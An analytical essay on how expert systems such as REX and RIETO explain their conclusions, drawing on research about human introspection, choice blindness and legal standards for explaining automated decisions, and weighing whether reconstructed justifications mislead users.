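REX explained a conclusion after the expert system had reached it. In 1994, Wick described this as one of three ways to arrange explanation and problem solving, and suggested that reconstruction could be useful in all of them. In the traditional arrangement, the two processes are largely independent, so the expert system solves the problem first and the explainer then communicates the solution to the user. In a more integrated arrangement, the expert system produces or uses explanations while it is reasoning, but keeps to its original strategy. In the most active arrangement, an explanation can make the system change its strategy.

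A program can use explanations in its reasoning because solving some problems involves explaining something. Wick's example is the investigation of a traffic accident, where working out how and why the crash happened is both the problem and its explanation. Similarly, the dam's expert system had to find what was causing the pressure, and a good answer already explains something. Lacave and Díez note that this is not usually counted as an explanation facility in rule-based systems, because generating hypotheses is their main purpose.

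In the integrated arrangement, an expert system might use an explanation routine to simulate the effects of several possible decisions and use the results to help choose among them. A program that diagnoses problems in dams could predict how each suspected cause would affect drainage and compare the predictions with the inspection report. Wick's proposal that an expert system raise its confidence in hypotheses supported by several problem-solving methods also belongs to this arrangement.

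Whether it should do so depends on how easily the explainer could have found support for a false hypothesis. Let *H* be the hypothesis that soil is eroding under the dam, *S* the event that the expert system concludes *H*, and *R* the event that the explainer finds a path to *H*. By Bayes' rule, the odds on *H* after both events are:

odds(*H* | *S*, *R*) = odds(*H*) × [P(*S* | *H*) / P(*S* | not *H*)] × [P(*R* | *S*, *H*) / P(*R* | *S*, not *H*)]

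The last fraction is the explainer's contribution. It is the chance of finding a path when the expert system's conclusion that there is erosion is right, divided by the chance of finding one when that conclusion is wrong. If the two chances are equal, the fraction is 1 and the explanation should not change anyone's confidence.

For example, suppose that erosion causes one in five cases of high pressure, so the odds start at 1 to 4. The expert system concludes erosion in 80% of the cases where it is present and 20% of those where it is not. Its conclusion multiplies the odds by 4, which brings the probability of erosion to 50%. The effect of a successful explanation then depends on the explainer:

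| Explainer | Finds a path if erosion is present | Finds a path if it is absent | Probability of erosion after a path is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a path to any conclusion it receives | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Uses mostly the same knowledge as the expert system | 95% | 85% | about 53% |
| Uses largely independent knowledge | 90% | 30% | 75% |

REX starts its search with the conclusion already fixed, so it could find a plausible explanation even for a false conclusion. The better an explainer is at finding a plausible path to any conclusion it receives, the weaker its success is as evidence that the conclusion is true.

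A separate knowledge base helps only if it doesn't repeat the expert system's mistakes. Suppose both knowledge bases contain the claim that broken pipes nearly always mean erosion, because it came from the same specialist or textbook. The expert system and the explainer will then agree whenever there are broken pipes, even when both are wrong. They may also use the same facts about the case, so if the inspector looked at the wrong pipes, a second path from the inspector's report will not reveal the error.

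Using a different method with the same knowledge can catch a mistake in how the expert system applied that knowledge. If a badly ordered rule led the system to a conclusion that its knowledge does not support, a second method might fail to reach that conclusion. If the second method does reach it, there is more reason to believe that the system applied its knowledge properly, but no more reason to believe that the knowledge itself is right. Wick's proposal conflates these two kinds of reassurance because it refers to a variety of methods.

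The error could be sizeable in a program like MYCIN, which combined two positive certainty factors *x* and *y* for the same conclusion as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*). Two rules with factors of .7 give .91, which may be reasonable if the rules rest on different evidence. If the second rule only restates the first, the program has counted the same evidence twice, and the factor should have stayed at .7.

Wick's version has an advantage over explaining only the winning hypothesis, because the expert system could request explanations of several. If the explainer finds good paths to erosion and none to its rivals, that gives the program more information than a path to erosion alone. The comparison is still not entirely fair, because textbooks cover some causes more fully than others. A common, well-studied fault will have many paths leading to it, whether or not this dam has it. A stricter check would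 have the explainer diagnose the dam from the facts, without access to the expert system's conclusion.

Failure to find a path can be more useful than success. The independent explainer in the table fails in 10% of the cases where the expert system is right about erosion and in 70% of those where the system is wrong. One failure would reduce the probability that the system is right from 50% to 12.5%. This assumes that the explainer's knowledge is fairly complete. If its textbooks have little on erosion, it may fail for that reason alone, and the failure would reveal a gap for the knowledge engineer to fill.

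An expert system that reopened the case after such a failure would be using Wick's most active arrangement. Wick expected the explanations in this arrangement to come usually from the user. An engineer working with the dam program might explain that a repair crew had broken the pipes the week before, and the program would have to drop erosion as the cause and look for another. With reconstruction, the program's own explainer might provide a similar reason for doubt, such as textbook knowledge that ground movement also breaks pipes. Wick thought this would be most useful where nobody knows whether the system's strategy is entirely sound, but described no program that worked this way.

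## Do human experts replay their reasoning or reconstruct it?

Wick also defended reconstruction by comparing it to how human specialists explain their solutions to problems. Wick argued that specialists no longer remember many of the details, and that they connect what they do remember with other knowledge, such as material from textbooks, much as REX connects its clues.

Wick then suggested that this freedom "may be in part responsible for the high quality of human explanations". The caution is appropriate, because experiments on memory can show that experts reconstruct their reasoning, but not that they explain well because they do so. Showing that would require comparing them with experts who remember what they did, and Wick cites no such comparison.

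For example, a mathematician who needs the integral of 2*x* cos(*x*²) may write down sin(*x*²) immediately, having seen hundreds of integrals of that form. If a student asks how, the mathematician will probably explain that substituting *u* = *x*², so that d*u* = 2*x* d*x*, turns the problem into the integral of cos *u*. The argument is sound, and the student can use it on the next problem. But the mathematician may not have made any substitution to get the answer, in which case the line of explanation came from a textbook.

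### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Wick based the claim about memory on *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), in which the psychologists Ericsson and Simon asked when researchers can use what people say about their thinking as evidence of how they think. They concluded that it depends on what the person was paying attention to.

In their model, short-term memory holds the few items, perhaps four, that a person is attending to. People can report these directly. Some pass into long-term memory before they fade, and the person may be able to retrieve them later. If a question concerns something the person never attended to, they have to infer the answer.

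For example, someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head has to keep track of the 7, the carried 3, the first product of 315 and so on until they reach 765. They can say all of this aloud. Someone adding 3 and 4 retrieves 7 from memory and has no steps to report.

With practice, more of a skill becomes automatic, like adding 3 and 4. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a program, which then runs faster but no longer makes its intermediate results available. Researchers used the same metaphor when they called MYCIN's rules compiled knowledge. The metaphor implies that experts will be worst at reporting the steps they have practised most, which may be the steps a beginner needs to hear.

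The timing of a question matters too. People who think aloud while they work mostly say what they are already attending to, which may slow them down a little but doesn't change how they solve the problem. Asking them to explain each step can change how they work, because they have to produce reasons that the task did not require. People questioned immediately after a short task can still draw on fresh memories. After a long series of tasks, a general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" encourages people to draw on what they know about how the tasks should be done.

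The wording of a question can also suggest the answer. Someone asked whether they used a particular subgoal could say yes without remembering doing so. It is much more likely that they remember using the subgoal if they mention it unprompted and it fits the other evidence about how they solved the problem.

Later experiments supported this distrust of after-the-fact explanations, finding substantial forgetting or fabrication on every task. They also led to advice that researchers check the accuracy of any such report rather than rely on a theory to guarantee it.

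All this is good evidence for the first half of Wick's argument. An expert who explains a diagnosis afterwards probably reconstructs much of it. But Ericsson and Simon regarded reconstruction as a source of error in research on thinking, and their work gives no reason to think reconstruction improves an explanation.

The same problem arises in building expert systems. A knowledge engineer gets many of the rules by asking specialists how they reach their conclusions, and their answers may be closer to the textbook than to what they do in practice. Some developers suspected that their early recorded sessions with experts had given them better material for explaining than for solving problems. A program built from such answers does follow them, so its trace accurately describes how the program reached its conclusion, even if the rules poorly describe how the expert reasons.

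### Plausible causes and actual causes

Forgetting a step does little harm if the person knows they have forgotten it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that people often supply a false cause instead and don't notice.

In their best-known experiment, they invited passers-by on commercial premises to take part in what looked like a consumer survey. Fifty-two people examined four pairs of nylon stockings, chose the one of the best quality and gave their reasons. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, perhaps because shoppers tend to hold off on the first things they see. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether it might have influenced them, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance that suggested they found the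 question strange.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who give reasons for a choice are mostly judging what would be a plausible cause. Knit, sheerness and weave are plausible reasons for preferring a pair of stockings, but its position on the table is not. This judgement may feel like introspection to the person making it.

An older experiment they describe is closer to what an expert system does, because it involved solving a problem. In 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a laboratory ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum, but most people could not find this on their own. After several minutes, Maier would walk past and casually set a cord swinging, and people then typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they had thought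 of it, they said things like "It just dawned on me." One participant, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees.

After persistent questioning, slightly under a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier had found another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, to be useless. Some participants saw this hint before the moving cord, and all of them credited it and denied that the moving cord had helped. This casts doubt on the correct reports too, since those people may only have picked the most plausible cause they could remember.

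### Do people know more than an observer does?

If people find the causes of their judgements by looking inward, they should identify those causes more accurately than outsiders can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre and rated her intelligence, her sympathy and flexibility towards clients, and how much they liked her. The researchers varied five things: whether the applicant was described as attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers then said how each of these had affected their ratings. Observers who had not seen the file predicted the effects from one-line descriptions.

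The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and the actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose predictions correlated .98 with the actual effects. On the other three judgements, the readers' reports were much closer to the observers' guesses than to the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same common beliefs about what influences people. They proposed that a correct report should count as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an informed outsider's guess.

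This would be a demanding standard for a reconstructive explainer. When it is coupled most loosely to the system, the explainer is in the same position as the observers. It can then describe the system's reasoning correctly only when the system happened to reason as the textbook would suggest.

### Objections to the experiments

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results cannot show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They add that they were poor at predicting which influences would matter, so this choice biased the results less than they intended. They also acknowledge that people in the stocking experiment may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

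*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) presses this last point. It argues that the experimental data are undermined by demand characteristics, cues that lead participants to give the answer they think the researcher expects. It also calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective, and objects to treating agreement with observers as evidence that people lack access to their own thinking. This last objection has some force, because a person could know directly that good grades raised their estimate of an applicant's intelligence even if an outsider could guess it correctly.

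The correlations in the table are also imprecise, because each rests on only five points, one for each feature the researchers varied. By the usual approximation, a correlation of .11 from five points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.86 to .90. Other critics objected to the statistical tests in several of these studies. A reanalysis of the job-applicant experiment found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes.

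Philosophers still disagree about how to interpret the stocking experiment. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical interpretations mistake what introspection is supposed to be about. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accept that people know a great deal about the contents of their minds, such as what they are attending to, feeling and planning, but doubt that people can observe the processes that connect these contents. A shopper who says "I liked the weave" may therefore be telling the truth about what they noticed and enjoyed, but this doesn't explain why they chose that pair, since the other three had the same weave.

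Ericsson and Simon reply that many of the inaccurate reports came from questions about information people had never attended to, so the participants had to infer their answers. On this view, people could still accurately report reasoning they did attend to, such as the steps in multiplying 17 by 45. But Ericsson and Simon largely agree with Nisbett and Wilson that, in the cases the latter studied, people were working out a likely cause rather than remembering one.

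### Defending a choice one did not make

Another limitation of the stocking experiment is that it shows position influenced people's choices in general, but not that any particular shopper's reason was false. Nearly thirty years later, a group at Lund University found a way to examine individual answers. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) describe their method as an attempt to revive a line of research that people had cited constantly but nobody had continued.

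Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick with a hidden second card to give participants the face they had just rejected.

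Participants noticed the switch immediately in 46 of the 354 switched trials, or 13%. Including the switches they reported noticing in an interview afterwards raised the figure to no more than 26%. Participants did not notice more switches when the faces were less alike. They noticed more when they had unlimited time to choose, but even then, with dissimilar faces, they immediately noticed no more than 27%.

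The researchers also compared the reasons people gave after a switch with those they gave for their real choices. Raters who did not know which were which found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some explanations after a switch mentioned a feature that only the substituted face had, which could not have been a reason for the original choice. Others mentioned a feature of the original face, such as a smile when the woman in the substituted photograph looked solemn, so at least part of the real reason had survived. Many were too general to assign to either face.

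Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it. The group later got similar results with tastes and smells. Participants detected no more than a third of those switches overall, and no more than half even for samples as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

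More recently, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found something like the reverse in *The right face at the wrong place*. People confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they seemed to have reached it by the wrong movement, and the rejection changed their later preferences. This experiment extends the same group's original work and is not an independent replication, but it suggests that people sometimes check what their hand did more closely than what they received.

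Choice blindness is strong evidence that sincere people can give false reasons and that a listener may be unable to tell. It is weaker evidence about how often they do so, since the experiments relied on secretly swapping photographs, which doesn't happen in ordinary life. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people normally invent reasons even without such interference, but their results do not establish it. Reasons given with and without a swap could sound alike because people invented all of them, or because invented and remembered reasons sound similar.

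### Why specialists are sometimes accurate

Choosing a face is also very different from diagnosing an infection. Nisbett and Wilson found professionals to be one of the few groups with some insight into their own judgements. In the studies they cite, clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from personality-test scores, or stockbrokers assessed companies from figures such as earnings ratios. Researchers worked out statistically how much each piece of information had influenced the decisions, and compared this with what the professionals said. There were serious discrepancies, but nearly every study found at least some agreement.

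Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to training. Psychologists learn that a high score on the schizophrenia scale indicates severe illness, so they can state the rule correctly whether or not they observe themselves using it. Car mechanics should likewise be fairly accurate about how they decide between ignition and carburettor trouble. One could test this explanation by asking stockbrokers how the colleague at the next desk weighs the information. If the answers predicted the colleague's decisions as well as the colleague's own account did, that account would contain no special self-knowledge.

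This is almost the process that Wick describes, with textbook knowledge filling in what the expert has forgotten. The account is accurate as long as the expert still works by the textbook. Experts who have developed their own shortcuts, or who have a bias that no textbook recommends, will misdescribe how they reasoned. Language models can likewise describe a textbook method that they did not use. Such explanations are therefore least reliable when an expert departs from standard practice, which is when a colleague would most want to know the real reason.

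### From people to machines

Psychological research supports Wick's description of human experts reasonably well, but it doesn't settle whether machines should explain their conclusions the same way. People reconstruct their reasoning largely because they have to. A physician has no complete record of the thoughts that led to a diagnosis, while an expert system has such a record or could easily keep one. The fact that people manage without a record is a weak reason for an expert system to set its own aside.

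The people in these experiments also tended to overlook causes that seemed too silly to mention, such as the position of the stockings. The order in which somebody had typed in MYCIN's rules was a cause of the same kind, and an explainer that selects for plausibility will tend to omit such causes.

Wick could reasonably reply that the aim is to copy good explanations, whatever their origin. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a machine's explanations should have a structure that people accept, and complains that researchers mostly rely on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. *Human-Generated Explanations of Inferences in Bayesian Networks* describes a study in which researchers instead asked human experts to explain inferences in a Bayesian network, which represents a problem as a set of variables linked by probabilities, and looked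 for features of the answers that programs could imitate.

But the experts in that study were explaining a network's inferences, so their skill cannot have come from forgetting how they had solved a problem themselves. Good human explainers choose a few relevant points, relate the details to a goal and notice when the listener is lost. A program could learn to do the same with material from its own trace. These skills are a reason to imitate how people present explanations, but they don't show where the content should come from.

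A more direct defence of reconstruction starts from the fact that people can be wrong about how they reached their own conclusions. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that it is a double standard to demand more of machines than of people. Patients accept a physician's reasons even though they may have been pieced together afterwards, and courts accept the reasons judges give. If we accept reconstructed reasons from people whose decisions can change lives, it seems unfair to reject them from an expert system.

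The argument works well against anyone who insists on a complete account of every computation. No physician could give one, and MYCIN's traces were hard to follow partly because they contained so much. The argument is weaker against someone who only wants the main evidence in the explanation to be the evidence the system used. An expert system can easily meet that request, so it seems fair to expect more of it than of a physician.

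Listeners also know from experience that people get tired, take dislikes and defend their mistakes, and can allow for this when they hear a physician's reasons, but few would think to ask whether a program had raised a question because of a rule's number. A false explanation from a program can also do more damage than one from a physician, since every hospital that uses the program may receive the same explanation, whereas a patient who doubts one physician can consult another.

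Even if the goal is to hold people and machines to the same standard, lowering the standard for machines is only one way to achieve it. Nisbett and Wilson advised social scientists not to rely on people's own accounts of what had influenced them. An employer investigating bias in hiring would likewise examine a manager's past decisions as well as the manager's stated reasons. Applying the same standard to an expert system would mean comparing its explanations with its trace.

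## Does an explanation built separately deceive the user?

RIETO's explanations would match the trace poorly, because RIETO never reads the trace. Kühn and Birk designed it that way deliberately, and at the end of their 1993 report they ask whether such an explainer deceives the user. They think it does not, because an end user wants a good plan and loses little if the explanation describes some other way of arriving at it. Their argument does not appeal to how people explain themselves.

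RIETO explains plans for machining metal parts on a lathe, which rotates the metal against a cutting tool. Each plan lists the cuts that make a rough blank into a finished part, and gives the tool, speed, feed (how far the tool advances in each rotation) and depth for every cut. In one of Kühn and Birk's examples, the plan makes a drive shaft from a cylinder in seven cuts, the first at 450 metres per minute. The user can question any of these values.

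### How RIETO chooses a reason

The rules in RIETO's knowledge base come from written documents, earlier cases and human experts. The knowledge base holds a formal version of each rule, which the program can reason with, and the original wording, which it displays. Links lead from a rule to its source and, where the knowledge engineers recorded one, to a reason for it. When a user selects a value and clicks "Why?", RIETO narrows down the rules by four criteria, in this order:

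1. Question pertinence: the rule's conclusion must concern the attribute in question, such as the size of an insert. At this stage, the rule may recommend a different size from the one in the plan.
2. Problem adequacy: the rule must apply to this part and this workshop. RIETO checks this by trying to prove each of the rule's conditions from the description of the problem.
3. Solution consistency: the plan must satisfy the rule's conclusion.
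4. Specificity: of the rules that remain, RIETO prefers the one that fits the case most closely. A rule about cast iron beats a rule about metals in general, and a narrow range of speeds beats a wide one.

The third criterion covers everything the rule recommends. If a rule limits both speed and feed, the plan has to stay within both limits, even if the user asked only about speed. Otherwise, the rule would support a slightly different plan.

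In the session that Kühn and Birk reproduce, the user selects the insert (the replaceable cutting edge) of the tool for the second cut and asks why its size is 15. RIETO displays rule rcm11, which recommends size 15 for cuts with a medium chip section. The rule meets the first criterion because it concerns the size of an insert, the second because the cut has a medium chip section, and the third because the plan follows the recommendation. If any other rules met all three criteria, none fitted the case more closely. The user then asks why rcm11 is valid and sees the reason stored with it. Clicking "Source?" displays the title of a basic textbook on lathe work.

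All of this can be true even if the planner never used rcm11. It might have applied another rule, or taken the first suitable insert on a list, and RIETO's answers would be the same. Kühn and Birk explain in a footnote that they left out a "how?" question because RIETO follows a purely reconstructive philosophy. This prevents RIETO from giving unfounded answers about steps it has no information on, but it leaves users with no way to find out what the planner did.

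RIETO's criteria also fall short of Kühn and Birk's own definition of a correct explanation, which requires the explanation to imply the detail in question. The third criterion only requires the rule and the plan to agree. A recommendation to keep the speed below 800 agrees with a speed of 450, but also with a speed of 200. A user who asks why the speed is 450 may therefore learn only why it is below 800. The preference for narrow ranges helps when the knowledge base contains a narrow one.

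### Asking "why not?"

In a "why not?" question, the user proposes a different value and asks what is wrong with it. RIETO first applies the same first two criteria to get a set *K* of rules that are relevant whatever the value. It then applies the third criterion twice, once to find the rules in *K* that agree with the plan (*K*ₚ) and once to find those that agree with the user's alternative (*K*ᵤ).

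An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that a plan for a long, thin shaft of cast iron sets a speed of 360 metres per minute, and that the user wonders about 310. The knowledge base contains three relevant recommendations, also invented:

| Recommendation | Agrees with 360 (plan) | Agrees with 310 (user) |
|---|---|---|
| Cast iron: below 400 | yes | yes |
| Ceramic insert: between 330 and 450 | yes | no |
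| Long, thin workpiece: below 320, to limit vibration | no | yes |

RIETO sorts these into arguments that support only the plan (*K*ₚ without *K*ᵤ), arguments that support only the alternative (*K*ᵤ without *K*ₚ) and arguments that allow both. The user sees all three groups and can decide whether vibration matters more than the advice about ceramic inserts.

If *K*ᵤ is empty, RIETO presents the best arguments for the plan. If *K*ₚ is empty, it tells the user that the alternative is better. This last step is flawed, at least as Kühn and Birk describe it, because if all the relevant rules recommended a third value, both sets would be empty and RIETO would endorse an alternative that no rule supports.

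### Three solutions

Kühn and Birk raise an objection to their own approach. They ask what good a convincing explanation is if nothing guarantees that the planner applied the knowledge it presents, or will apply it to similar problems later. They accept this objection from developers, who need a trace, but argue that end users mainly need an accurate idea of how good the plan is.

The argument depends on the distances between three solutions to the same problem. *S*ₒ is the best solution in practice, *S*ₚ is the planner's solution, and *S*ₑ is the one for which the explainer has the most convincing arguments. Ideally, all three are the same. The planner misleads the user when *S*ₚ is far from *S*ₒ, and the explainer misleads the user when *S*ₑ is far from *S*ₒ. The distance between *S*ₚ and *S*ₑ matters less.

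They add that *S*ₑ is probably better than *S*ₚ. A planner has to settle every detail of a plan and may have to ignore relevant knowledge to finish, while an explainer can consider everything known about one detail.

The following speeds, in metres per minute, are invented. The first row continues the example of the thin shaft.

| Case | Best (*S*ₒ) | Planner (*S*ₚ) | Explainer (*S*ₑ) | Planner's error | Explainer's error | Distance between *S*ₚ and *S*ₑ |
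|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence holds | 300 | 360 | 310 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Defence fails | 300 | 310 | 380 | 10 | 80 | 70 |

In the first case, the planner skipped the recommendation about vibration. The explainer's best arguments include it and support 310, so a user who follows them gets a better shaft. A trace would have helped less, because it could contain only what the planner had considered. At most, an experienced machinist might have noticed that vibration was missing from the trace.

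In the second case, the planner chose a low speed because it had also chosen a heavy feed, and a higher speed at that feed would wear out the tool. The explainer considers the speed by itself and makes a strong case for 380. Kühn and Birk count the ability to concentrate on one detail as an advantage, but here it causes the error.

The user cannot tell these cases apart, because nobody at the lathe knows *S*ₒ. The only distance that anyone can measure is the one that Kühn and Birk consider less important. It is informative, because the planner's error and the explainer's error must add up to at least the distance between their solutions:

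|*S*ₚ − *S*ₑ| ≤ |*S*ₚ − *S*ₒ| + |*S*ₒ − *S*ₑ|

If the planner's and the explainer's speeds differ by 50, at least one of them is wrong by 25 or more. That is a good reason to check the speed before starting the machine, though it doesn't show which value is more accurate.

A more basic problem is that the argument compares answers, while the charge of deception is about reasons. In the session about the insert, the best size, the planner's size and the explainer's size could all be 15. All the distances would then be zero, even if the planner had not used rcm11. Kühn and Birk have shown that this may not matter to someone who only wants the right insert, but not that the user has a true belief about where the 15 came from.

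### Does the explainer take sides?

The argument from three solutions also assumes that the user finds out about *S*ₑ. Kühn and Birk write that a reconstructive explanation is not biased by the planner and can criticize it, whereas a trace-based tool always favours the planner's solution. But earlier in the same report, they acknowledge that the third criterion "introduces a bias in favor of the given solution".

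In the thin shaft example, the third criterion removes the recommendation about vibration. A user who asks "why 360?" will probably see the recommendation about ceramic inserts, because it agrees with the plan and gives the narrower range. The explainer's arguments may favour 310 overall, but the answer doesn't mention 310.

RIETO has a safeguard for plans that its knowledge does not support. If rules pass the first two criteria but none passes the third, it tells the user that it cannot justify the value and lists the rules that recommend something else. A program that only replays its trace has no such safeguard, because it always has a trace to replay.

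However, a single rule that supports the plan is enough to prevent this message. Suppose a speed is so poor that each relevant rule has only a 20% chance of supporting it, independently of the others. With three relevant rules, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. With ten rules it is about 89%, although on average eight of the ten would count against the speed. The safeguard will therefore work less often on subjects for which RIETO's knowledge base contains more rules.

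"Why not?" questions correct more of the bias because they restore the rules that the third criterion removed, but the user has to think of an alternative first. Kühn and Birk expect even moderately knowledgeable users to have some idea of what the plan should contain. That is reasonable for machinists, but a beginner who doesn't know that 360 might be too fast will not ask about 310.

The "info?" question is better for a beginner because it returns every rule that passes the first two criteria. The user would see all three recommendations about the shaft without having to guess, but would still have to notice that one of them conflicts with the plan. RIETO as a whole is therefore much less one-sided than its "Why?" button, though a user in a hurry may never press the other buttons.

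Southwick describes a "closed world assumption" in conversation, by which listeners conclude that something is false if they expected the speaker to mention it and the speaker did not. Someone who asks why the speed is 360 and gets one good reason will probably assume there was no serious objection. Southwick's review also describes work on how a program could anticipate such a conclusion and change its answer to prevent it. RIETO could easily do this by adding that there is one conflicting recommendation.

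Chandrasekaran (1990), in *Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving*, calls reconstruction "concocting" and compares it to a mathematical proof, which can persuade readers that a theorem is true without showing how anyone discovered it. This analogy might seem to excuse an explanation that omits how the system reached its conclusion.

The comparison works well for proofs because a valid proof of a theorem rules out a valid proof of the opposite, so it does no harm if the mathematician looked only for arguments in favour. But RIETO's knowledge base includes recommendations as well as strict rules, and sound recommendations can conflict, as they do over the thin shaft. When they conflict, a search that keeps only the supporting recommendations can mislead the user even if every sentence it produces is correct.

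### What else the user may need

Even a perfectly balanced version of RIETO would leave some of a user's questions unanswered, such as what the planner will do next time. After reading rcm11, a workshop might order a box of size 15 inserts for next month's medium cuts. But if the planner actually took the first suitable insert on a list, and someone has since reordered the list, the next plan may call for size 12. The explanation gave good advice about cutting metal, but the workshop couldn't rely on it to predict the planner. Kühn and Birk include this worry in the objection they answer but treat it as the developers' concern, although anyone who uses a planner every day also forms expectations about when to trust it.

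Faults are similarly hard to locate. When RIETO reports that it cannot justify a speed, an engineer learns that something is wrong, perhaps with the plan or the knowledge base, but not which step went wrong. Kühn and Birk would reply that the engineer should look at a trace, which is a sensible division of work as long as developers are the ones who discover the faults. But the person at the lathe will often be the first to notice an odd plan. With only RIETO to consult, that person can report that the speed looks too high, but not that the planner ignored the length of the shaft.

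RIETO also shares its knowledge base with the planner, so an error there can affect both. If a misprint in a handbook gives 380 where it should give 300, the planner may choose 380 and RIETO may justify it. The distance between their solutions is zero, although both are wrong by 80. Kühn and Birk say that detaching RIETO from the planner allows "independent verification" of a plan, but in a case like this only the method is independent. A trace wouldn't reveal the error either, since it would display the same false rule. The "Source?" question might help, because it directs the user to a book that they can compare with another.

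People who contest refusals of credit, jobs and university places may need to know what the decision was based on. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) define an explanation as an account of how a decision was actually reached, and a justification as reasons for finding the decision acceptable. They warn that a justification can be strategic. In their example, a company automatically rejects job applicants who live outside a wealthy neighbourhood and says it wants to support the local economy, when the real purpose may be to exclude poorer or more ethnically diverse areas. If so, a rejected applicant could prove that local hiring does nothing for the local economy and still be rejected, because the company never relied on that reason.

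The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this problem in a case about a customer whose data the company Dun & Bradstreet had processed automatically. In February 2025, the court ruled that such a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the company must also describe any discrepancy between its real profile of the customer and the result it had given her, so that she could contest the decision effectively. The description must also be intelligible. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A raw trace would probably fail these requirements because few customers could follow it, and a pure reconstruction would fail because it does not describe what the company did.

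Even so, a person needs more than an accurate report in order to object. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that contesting a decision takes "transparency of rationale" as well as transparency about the system. An applicant who learns that the company filtered by address still needs to know why it considers this acceptable. In a case study of admissions to French universities, Tajouri and colleagues found that rejected applicants mostly want both an explanation and a justification. One head of department in that study admitted that selecting by grades instead of motivation is "more practical and more protective for teaching teams". A university could easily justify using grades without mentioning this, and applicants would then not know a fact they might want to challenge.

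### Being able to disagree

By Southwick's standard, an explanation should leave the user able to act on a conclusion or refute it. An explanation does not have to describe the system's reasoning to do this, so a reconstructive explainer can meet the standard, and in some ways RIETO meets it better than a trace would.

Kühn and Birk give the example of a recommendation for rough cuts in cast iron, stored with the reason that the tool would otherwise wear quickly. A machinist who needs one part urgently and does not mind ruining an insert has grounds for ignoring the recommendation. A physician had no such grounds for ignoring MYCIN's tetracycline rule. RIETO lists opposing arguments and refers to textbooks, which also gives users something to disagree with.

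By the same standard, the answer to a single "why?" question is poor. It gives a supporting rule but omits the objections, so the user may be satisfied with the plan but unable to challenge it. The user of the thin-shaft plan needs the recommendation about vibration more than another reason to accept 360.

It also matters which claim the user wants to refute. RIETO can supply evidence that 360 is not a good speed, but not that the planner ignores vibration, because that is a claim about the planner itself. A workshop can manage with only the first kind of evidence when deciding whether to run one plan, but it needs both when deciding whether to buy the planner.

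### Justifying an answer and reporting a process

What a reconstructed explanation can honestly claim therefore depends on what the explainer has examined. For the insert, the possible claims include these:

| Claim | What it takes to support it |
|---|---|
| A textbook recommends size 15 for cuts like this one | One applicable rule and its source |
| The system's knowledge favours size 15 overall | All the relevant rules, including those that disagree |
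| The planner chose size 15 because of rcm11 | A record of what the planner did |
| The planner will choose size 15 for similar cuts | Knowledge of the planner's method, or tests on other plans |

RIETO's answer to "why?" supports the first claim. Its answers to "info?" and "why not?" can support the second, within the limits of its knowledge base. RIETO has no basis for the third or fourth. An explainer with adjustable coupling, like REX, could support the third if its operator restricted it to the rules the planner had used.

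Calling the explanation a justification makes clear that it is not meant to support the third claim. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) defends this approach for systems whose workings nobody can follow. It distinguishes motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. People expect an explanation to give motivating reasons, and they feel cheated when they find that it doesn't. A justification only has to give normative reasons, which it can do even if the system worked in some other way.

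Babic and colleagues compare this to an appeal court. The appeal judge asks whether the reasons in the trial judge's opinion are sound, and does not try to discover what motivated the trial judge. A trial judge who used to be a prosecutor may have been inclined to believe the police, but the decision can stand if the written reasons are good enough. They accept extreme exceptions, such as evidence of a bribe.

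The comparison partly supports Kühn and Birk, but a court of appeal has protections that a user of RIETO may lack. The losing side can argue that the reasons are bad, and the judge can overturn the decision. RIETO's "why not?" question resembles such a hearing, while its "why?" question is more like reading only the winner's submission. Judges are also under pressure to follow their published reasons in later cases, which makes those reasons a partial guide to future decisions, but displaying rcm11 does not constrain the planner in this way.

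Labelling the explanation as a justification answers the objection that it misreports the planner's reasoning, but opens it to the objection that it argues only one side. The second objection is easier to address, because the missing arguments are already in the knowledge base. The label also does not make a misleading argument acceptable. Babic and colleagues note that a narrative is a worse justification to the extent that it misleads.

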